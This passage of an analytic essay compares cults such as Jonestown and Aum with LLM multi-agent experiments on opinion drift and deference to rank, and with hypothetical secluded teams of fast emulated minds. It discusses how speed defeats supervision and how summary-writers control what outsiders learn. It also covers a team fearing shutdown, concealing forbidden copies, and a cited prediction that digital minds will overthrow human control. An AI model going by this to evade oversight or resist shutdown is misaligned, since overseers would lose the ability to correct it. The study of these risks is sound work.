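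Chen and colleagues did include a proper comparison in another experiment, in which agents repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma. In this game two players do best together if both cooperate, but each gains by betraying the other. Without extremists, agents running GPT-5.5 cooperated in 95.4 per cent of their moves. With five agents that always betrayed their partners, the figure fell to 83.0 per cent. The five agents' own moves account for less than half of that fall, so ordinary agents must also have become less cooperative. In the exchanges the paper reproduces, ordinary agents wrote that cooperation felt unsafe and that they were protecting themselves. This is a sensible reaction to betrayal and does not mean they had adopted the extremists' outlook.

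### Groups compared with the same agents alone

Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, compared agents that talked to each other with agents that did not, which was not done for the election or the financial crisis. They gave 25 agents everyday roles, such as nurse or shop owner, and opinions spread evenly across both sides of a political question. The agents discussed the question for ten rounds. In matching runs, the same agents answered ten times but saw only their own earlier replies.

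In 98 of 108 runs, the groups ended with less variety of opinion than the same agents alone. Groups lost between 70 and 86 per cent of their variety on average, depending on which of three kinds of network connected them. Agents alone lost 44 per cent on average, almost all of it between the first answer and the second, so discussion does not account for the groups' whole loss.

The groups seldom compromised. Equal numbers of agents started on each side, so averaging their views would have left the group near neutral. But in 53 runs, every agent that still had an opinion ended on the same side, and in 21 of these every agent held the strongest opinion the scale allowed. On average, groups became more extreme, while agents alone became more moderate. Evaporative cooling cannot explain this, because no agent left. Groups of people also tend to become more extreme when they discuss a question,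 but usually in the direction they already leaned. These groups had no initial lean, so the direction may have come from the language model's bias or from chance in the early exchanges.

Fadel and colleagues also tried to slow the process. Their most effective method hid the agents' names and presented the arguments for each side separately. If one side had almost disappeared, the method showed that side's earlier arguments again, which at Jonestown would have been like rereading Christine Miller's objections aloud after the crowd had silenced her. It also made agents that had stopped changing their minds answer a devil's advocate. None of the 108 runs with this method ended in complete agreement, but most still lost at least half their variety, typically about one round later than without it.

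These were small models, far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and about half of the agents had an instruction to favour information that supported their beliefs. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte tested newer and larger models on subsidies for electric cars in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026). They gave ten agents firm opinions and followed them for 20 rounds. In the five models tested without discussion, every agent stayed on its assigned side throughout.

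When the agents held discussions, the outcome depended on the model. Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed in two camps, and GPT-4.1's supporters of subsidies became more extreme. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol moved closer together, as did those running Claude Opus 5. By the end, 40 per cent of the Claude Opus 5 agents had left their assigned side.

Labels that tied agents to a group had the strongest effect, but mainly on GPT-4.1 agents, which grew further apart when labeled. No group that started neutral split into opposing camps by itself. Because the researchers supplied the labels, the results show how agents respond to a division between "us" and "them", but not whether they would create one.

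### Why one study found little drift

Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They based 1,238 personas on respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, and had them talk in pairs about subjects such as pensions and farming. Each agent had about six conversations with different partners and remembered summaries of the earlier ones. Depending on the model, only 1.9 to 6.4 per cent of the agents changed their values over time, but more than half had failed to express their assigned values from the start.

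| Study | Contact between agents | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 104 agents with about six neighbours each, including five extremists | Opinions before and after discussion | Large shifts in three models; one largely reversed its shift |
| Fadel and colleagues | 25 agents, reading about six others or all 24 for ten rounds | Groups and the same agents alone | Less variety in 98 of 108 groups |
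| Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues | Ten agents, all reading one another for 20 rounds | The same agents with and without discussion | Some models gave way; others held firm or hardened |
| Atif and colleagues | Pairs, with about six conversations per agent | The first two conversations and the whole history | Few agents drifted |

The early failure helps explain the low rate of drift, because an agent that has already fallen back on its model's usual opinions has little room to drift further. The opinions of the solo agents that Fadel and colleagues tested similarly bunched together by the second answer and then hardly moved. Part of that early change may come from the instructions, which told agents only in the first round to match the strength of their wording to their assigned opinion. Even so, the two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions suggest.

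The agents also came under different amounts of pressure. Agents in pairs met one partner at a time, so they never faced a majority. In the larger groups, agents heard from the same members every round, so once one side was ahead they read its arguments repeatedly. A closed human group is more like the larger groups, because its members hear the same people every day.

The measures differed too. A person can change their mind about immigration without changing the broad values that the survey covers. Atif and colleagues also compared the first two conversations with a complete history that included those two, which makes a later change harder to detect. These differences in method don't explain why models gave opposite results under identical conditions in the experiment on car subsidies. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general conclusion either that AI agents drift together or that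 they keep their values.

### Harmful requests from agents of higher status

Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether AI agents defer to rank much as Stanley Milgram's participants obeyed a man who seemed to have authority. They gave two agents unequal roles, such as police captain and lieutenant or bishop and priest, and had one ask the other for something a language model should refuse.

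Agents in all six models complied somewhat more often with requests from a superior than with those from a subordinate. For GPT-5 agents, the rates were 7.4 and 5.2 per cent. The difference was at most 3.7 percentage points in any model and tended to be smaller in larger models. When GPT-5 agents were instructed not to defer to superiors, they complied with less than half a per cent of requests from either group. The exact rates are uncertain because another model judged whether agents had complied, and human checkers agreed with it only about four times in five.

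Compliance also fell slightly as the conversations went on, whereas in norm escalation people become more willing to comply. The effect of rank barely changed. The requests did not build on one another as Jim Jones's loyalty tests did, and some were trivial, such as asking for a dirty joke. The experiment therefore shows that rank can influence agents a little, but it does not test whether a superior could lead them in small steps to something they would have refused at the start.

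### Roles, shared history and the cost of leaving

Researchers wrote the roles in all these experiments. They instructed some agents to be extremists and gave the captain a higher rank than the lieutenant. No agent had to win or keep followers, so these results don't show whether a group of agents would produce a leader like Asahara on its own.

The agents also had very little shared history. In the ten-round discussions, each reply was limited to about a hundred words, so an agent wrote roughly a thousand words in total. Peoples Temple recorded hundreds of tapes, and its members had known one another for years before their first loyalty test. Fast agents could build a long history in a few days, but these experiments ended long before that.

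The agents could not leave, but they also had no savings, home or relatives in the group, and nobody punished them for disagreeing. No human group in the historical record combined these conditions. Many of the processes that may have driven the human groups could not operate in the experiments. Moderates could not leave, and agents had no reason to compete in devotion unless their instructions gave them one. That left mostly persuasion and conformity, which were enough to produce one-sided opinions on immigration, but no experiment tested whether they could lead agents to accept a killing.

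In most of the experiments, all the agents in a group also ran the same language model. Twenty-five copies of one model with different roles are probably less varied than twenty-five people, so agreement among them is less surprising. A group running different models might have disagreed for longer, or the others might have come to agree with whichever model changed its position least.

### Moltbook

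In early 2026, agents briefly seemed to have started a religion without anyone telling them to. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January, and more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Agents there posted about a crustacean-based religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents over nine days, reports that governments, economies and organised religion appeared spontaneously within three to five days. It also found 21 times as much friendly sentiment towards humans as hostile sentiment.

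Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, disputes that the most famous episodes were spontaneous. Agents on Moltbook normally woke at fixed intervals of four hours or more to read and post, but a human owner could tell an agent to post at any moment. The more irregular an agent's timing, therefore, the more likely it is that a human was involved. Among the 7,807 agents with enough posts to classify, about 27 per cent were regular, 37 per cent were irregular and the rest were somewhere between.

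Li then traced six widespread phenomena back to the agents that first posted about them. Three of these agents had irregular timing, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify. None was clearly acting on its own. Li concludes that the stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", but this count doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Humans probably started about half of the phenomena, and there is no good evidence that agents started the others.

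Other evidence also suggests that humans were involved. Security researchers found that the 1.5 million agents the site claimed belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, and a flaw let people post as any agent. Some of the most widely shared screenshots came from marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. After a security breach closed the site for about 44 hours, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it reopened, 88 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall.

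Agents left to themselves did not build much on one another's posts. Almost 94 per cent of comments were direct replies to a post, not part of a longer exchange. Signs of human prompting halved in less than one step down a chain of replies, which suggests that a provocative post seldom set the tone for long. *Agents in the Wild* found that only about 4 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, and that the agents that wrote most about consciousness interacted least. Unlike human recruits, an agent that posted about Crustafarianism had no family to leave or property to hand over, and it rarely got replies from the agents it addressed.

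## What a secluded team of fast minds would share with these groups

Unlike the AI agents in these experiments, a team of emulated people would remember their earlier lives and form friendships and rivalries, and they might spend what feels to them like decades on one project. They might also be able to do a great deal while cut off from everyone else. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so predictions about such a team rest on essays, thought experiments and the record of ordinary people in closed groups.

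### What writers have predicted

The economist Robin Hanson expects digital minds to take their values from their culture, as people do, and those values to drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he sees no reason for their natural rate of drift to differ much from ours, if they inherit our mixture of reluctance to change and admiration for cultural activists. But they would live faster, so their values would move away from today's faster too.

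Hanson does not want humans to prevent this. He thinks modern culture is already drifting towards norms that cannot sustain a society, because there are too few distinct cultures and bad norms carry too little penalty. He sees falling birth rates as one symptom. Digital minds could multiply until their wages fell to subsistence level, and then groups with harmful norms would fail. *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* describes this as the most likely solution.

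A secluded team's norms would drift without competition to correct them, because its sponsor would pay for its computers however those norms turned out, and no rival team would replace it. But Hanson is writing about whole civilisations, and the drift he describes has no fixed direction. His argument gives a reason to expect a team's norms to change, but not to move towards violence.

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that a person should value whatever an ideal version of that person would value. He imagines a ghostly self that makes copies, experiments on its own mind while other copies watch for trouble, and eventually builds a civilisation. He would defer to the ghosts early on, but lose confidence as they became harder to understand. He also wonders how far apart two such civilisations would end up after nearly identical starts.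 More supervision does not settle the matter, because if ten copies must think for a thousand years before approving each step, he sees no reason to stop at ten, or to leave the supervisors unsupervised.

Closed groups give some reason to doubt a proposal that Carlsmith called reasonable. A reader had replied that people could improve themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next. In Peoples Temple, members who had got used to public confession went on to vote for beatings, so the earlier steps had already changed the people judging each new one. Comparing the group with its starting point would have revealed more than judging each step by itself.

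Gwern Branwen's *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* (2012) takes its title from a room in a Japanese cartoon where a year passes during one day outside. Researchers sealed in such a room would have only what they had brought. If they fell into groupthink, no outsider could tell them their approach was crazy. Branwen expects they would waste their time rather than hurt anyone. He thinks emulated people would escape most of these problems because they could still send messages, switch to another task while waiting for a reply, or slow down to ordinary speed.

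In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Stuart Armstrong says that nobody would accept a plan to lock safety researchers in a house without internet for ten years, but that people are more willing when the researchers are simulated. He thinks a copy of himself left to consider morality for ten thousand years would be very likely to drift. Giving ten copies a week each to work on some theorems seems much safer to him.

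Writing about biologically enhanced people deals more with close communities than with seclusion. *HIA and X-risk part 2*, by a researcher who writes as TsviBT, collects ways in which raising human intelligence might make AI more dangerous, including some that the author does not believe. The first enhanced people might form a cohesive group, make the same mistakes and check one another's flaws less. Other people would find it harder to notice when the group was wrong or lying, and persecution might make its members reckless. These problems could all arise even if the enhanced people lived in ordinary cities.

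### How much could happen in a day

Dividing inside time by the speed-up factor gives the time that passes for everyone else.

| Period | Inside time | At a factor of 10 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Red Army's purge, including the criticism before the first death | About 2 months | 6 days | 14 hours | 1½ hours |
| Jonestown, from the mass move to the deaths | 16 months | 7 weeks | 5 days | 12 hours |
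| Peoples Temple, from the first talk of mass suicide to the deaths | 5 years | 6 months | 18 days | 44 hours |
| Aum, from Majima's death to the subway attack | 6½ years | 8 months | 24 days | 57 hours |
| Heaven's Gate, from the Class to the deaths | 21 years | 2 years | 11 weeks | 8 days |

If a team ran 10 times faster than its supervisor, a supervisor who looked in once a day would see it once every ten days of the team's time. At 1,000 times faster, the gap between visits would be 2.7 years, which is longer than the time between the mass move to Jonestown and its end. To look in once per week of the team's time, the supervisor would have to do so every ten minutes, day and night. If the supervisor slept for eight hours, the team would go unsupervised for eleven months of its own time.

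These conversions assume that how fast norms change depends on what members experience. This is plausible for persuasion, conformity and competition because they happen through conversation, and people who all think 1,000 times faster can also talk to one another 1,000 times faster. The finding that opinions converged within ten rounds of messages fits this assumption, but it comes from AI agents rather than people.

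Other steps would still depend on outside events, which would happen at ordinary speed. Jonestown's first white night came after a lawyer arrived with court papers, and Aum attacked the subway because a police raid was coming. For a team thinking 1,000 times faster than humans, two such events three months apart would be 250 years apart. If a group escalates mainly because outsiders keep provoking it, speeding it up may give it long periods of calm. The table also can't serve as a forecast, because the human groups took anywhere from months to decades to go from seclusion to the first deaths.

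### Isolation and control of information

Speed isolates people even if nobody forbids them to talk to outsiders. Branwen calculates that for a mind running 365 times faster than normal, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take over six minutes. At 1,000 times, an email reply that took an hour would seem to take about six weeks. Many people would probably stop asking outsiders about anything that could not wait, though this is a guess.

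The engineer Keith Henson carried this idea much further. *Henson On Ems* describes his vision of emulated people living a million times faster than us and splitting into separate cultures. Each culture would fill a sphere about 300 metres in radius, because Henson assumed that people would stay close enough to get replies within two seconds of their own experienced time. At a factor of 1,000, the same rule would give a radius of 300 kilometres. Two teams running at that speed could therefore talk normally from different cities, and each could have friends in the other. Although its speed cuts a team off from slower people, it would be isolated from other fast teams only if its sponsor decided to isolate it.

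Bringing friends and family along would help less, because relatives who moved in would no longer be outsiders. Many residents of Jonestown had relatives there too. A commenter in Armstrong's discussion proposed a virtual town of at least thirty people, and ideally a few hundred, including the researchers' friends and families. The town would run about 260 times faster than normal, so its residents would do five years of thinking in one week. Living in the town might keep the researchers from going mad with loneliness, but it would not give them contact with outsiders.

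Somebody would also have to choose what the team could read, and a sponsor worried about leaks would probably restrict its internet access. Even with no restrictions, a team running at 1,000 times human speed would experience nearly three years between one day's newspapers and the next, so most of what members read would be their own writing. Jones had to broadcast over loudspeakers for hours to become his followers' main source of news, whereas a fast team would become its own main source by default.

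Outsiders could not read everything the team wrote, so they would rely on summaries, and the member who wrote the summaries would control what outsiders knew about the team. Jonestown's mail censors had that power. The historical evidence for this is good, but whether a team would use that power dishonestly depends on whether it had something to hide.

### Leaving, pausing and running time

An emulated person cannot leave on foot. Leaving requires a computer somewhere else, which the sponsor could either refuse or easily provide. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book on emulated people, describes two alternatives to death that Hanson considers. Emulated people could retire to a very slow and cheap speed, or go into storage and wake from time to time. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, running a mind twice as fast takes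 about twice the computing power, but storing it takes roughly the same memory at any speed. A sponsor could therefore let any member pause for very little money.

Pausing would protect the member who paused but might make the group worse. If a team ran at 1,000 times human speed, a member who paused overnight after a quarrel would return to colleagues who had spent most of a year without hearing any objections. Evaporative cooling could then lead the group to demand more of its members. Forbidding pauses would prevent that but would trap members in any contest to look devoted. A sponsor could stop the whole team whenever one member asked for a break, though the others might come to resent anyone who used the rule. These are deductions from models, and no group has tried such an arrangement.

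Leaving could be unusually easy. Someone who spent ten years in a team running at 1,000 times ordinary speed would be gone for less than four ordinary days, so their job, home and friends would still be there. Members of Heaven's Gate had little of that left after two decades in the group. But if the original person survived the scan, they would still be living in the home and doing the job. The emulation would then have no earlier life to go back to, and its only close relationships might be inside the team.

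Hunger and exhaustion may have contributed to the deaths at Jonestown and on Mount Haruna, but a secluded team of fast minds need not suffer either. Hanson expects emulated people in virtual reality never to feel hunger or intense pain, according to Reason. Such deaths can still happen without these hardships, as they did among the members of Heaven's Gate, who died in a comfortable mansion.

Whoever divided up the computing power could use it to control the other members. They could slow a critic to half speed, leaving that person half as much time to prepare an answer, or restart someone from a copy made before their doubts began. Armstrong says he does not know how he would react if he knew that his emotions and tiredness could be manipulated. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts a class hierarchy based on speed. If he is right, speed would be a scarce reward that insecure members could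 compete for.

Stored copies could also change what members meant by killing. A team might tell itself that deleting a colleague was harmless because a copy from last year still existed. This belief would be more reasonable than the similar ones Aum and Heaven's Gate held about death, and so might be easier to act on.

### Leaders and teams of copies

A research team would probably start with a director whose powers came from a contract. Max Weber called this legal authority, and it depends on someone being able to enforce the rules. If the team ran at 1,000 times human speed and the sponsor took two weeks to investigate a complaint, the member who made it would experience 38 years under the same director. The director could become as hard to overrule as Jones without any of his charisma. A team could also do without a director, but the damage at Leverage suggests that this would not make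 it safe.

The easiest way to enlarge a team would be to copy its best member. Hanson expects emulated people to form "clans" of copies. No human group has ever been made up of copies of one person, so there is no direct historical precedent. Copies would begin with the same blind spots, and an argument that misled one would probably mislead the others. A team of copies would have nobody like Christine Miller, who argued against the mass suicide at Jonestown, unless the original person was like her.

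False enforcement might be harder among copies, at least at first, because each would know that the others had started with the same doubts. That advantage would shrink as their experiences diverged. A commenter on *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* expects a much faster copy to diverge quickly, because the commenter's own values have changed over the past ten years. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* similarly predicts that an emulation would diverge from the person it came from, so that without countermeasures it would have to keep studying her to go on understanding her goals. At 1,000 times human speed, an hour's talk with her would take six weeks of the emulation's time.

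People who stay in touch with their families also change over ten years, and most don't become dangerous. A team that diverged from the people who sent it would be less representative of them, but it would become violent only if other conditions were present too.

### Fear of shutdown and shared secrets

Jones had to invent soldiers who would parachute into Jonestown, but a team running on somebody else's computers would have a real reason for fear, because its sponsor could stop it at any moment. The team's speed would make an unresolved threat worse. If the team knew its sponsor was holding a one-hour meeting on whether to end the project, members running at 1,000 times human speed would have six weeks to decide what to do, about as long as the killings on Mount Haruna lasted.

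A sponsor could avoid this by pausing the team first and discussing it afterwards, which no government besieging a building can do. Members wouldn't notice the time passing, but they would know that they could be paused and might never wake up. How much they feared this would depend on whether they trusted the sponsor to restart them. The sponsor's tactics might also matter, as the FBI's seem to have done at Waco and in Montana. *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* compares strict human control over digital minds to slavery and predicts that the minds will eventually overthrow it.

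A secluded team would also have secrets from the beginning, since dangerous research is one of the most likely reasons to seclude it. Those secrets would be legitimate, unlike the hidden crimes that bound Aum's inner circle together, but a team might also acquire a guilty secret by making a forbidden copy of a member or concealing a failed experiment. If the penalty for admitting it was the end of the whole team, even members who had done nothing wrong would have a reason to keep quiet. In Aum, concealment led to murder, but extending that from a Japanese religious group to a team of emulated scientists is an argument by analogy.

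### Reasons to doubt the comparison

A sponsor could choose its team, whereas these groups took in almost anyone who would accept their demands. The sponsor could avoid hiring people as vulnerable as many of those in the troubled groups Ozy Brennan studied. It could also test candidates more thoroughly than any employer can now. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that people could observe digital minds in many simulated situations, and perhaps read their thoughts.

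Selection would remove some risks and might add others. Few people with young children or close friends would agree to decades of seclusion. Those who did might believe that humanity's survival depended on their work, which is itself a risk. Choosing people of good character would also give only limited protection, since Jones's earliest followers had defied racial segregation. *3. Uploading* warns against assuming that a human mind is safe just because it is human.

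An emulation might not be a faithful copy of the person the sponsor chose. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, also by TsviBT, rates the danger of altered values much higher for brain emulation than for other ways of increasing intelligence. Scientists would have to fill gaps in their knowledge of the brain with whatever seemed to work, and the parts that matter most for values may be especially hard to model. A member could therefore change for reasons that have nothing to do with the group, and the history of Jonestown or Aum would not help predict such a change.

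Complete records are a stronger reason to expect a different outcome. A computer could store every word and every state of each emulated brain. The *Overview* also lists the ability to repeat a computation exactly and to split one running mind into two. Investigators could rerun a disastrous meeting without its leader, or with one more dissenter, and find out what made the difference. They could also wake a copy of a member saved on the first day and ask it whether the team's latest plan was acceptable. That copy would share the team's training but not its years of small steps. It would judge better if it saw only the plan, because years of the team's arguments might persuade it too.

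Someone would still have to read the records. Suppose a team exchanges 50,000 words for each day it experiences, and a supervisor can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour shift. Four or five supervisors could keep up with a team running at 10 times human speed, but a team at 1,000 times would need more than 400, or AI systems to do the reading. Recording everything could also do harm, because members who could never speak in private might not discover that others had doubts too.

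The team's task may matter most. A computer can check a proof whatever has happened to the people who wrote it, so Armstrong's ten copies with their theorems could do little damage in a week. But sponsors would have less reason to seclude a team for a task that outsiders could easily judge. If the team had to decide what a powerful AI should value, Carlsmith's problem would return, because outsiders might be unable to tell an insight from a mistake. Carlsmith thinks outsiders could still recognise some conclusions as errors, and gives torturing cats as an example. Outsiders could also refuse a plan that involved killing people, as long as the team described it as killing.
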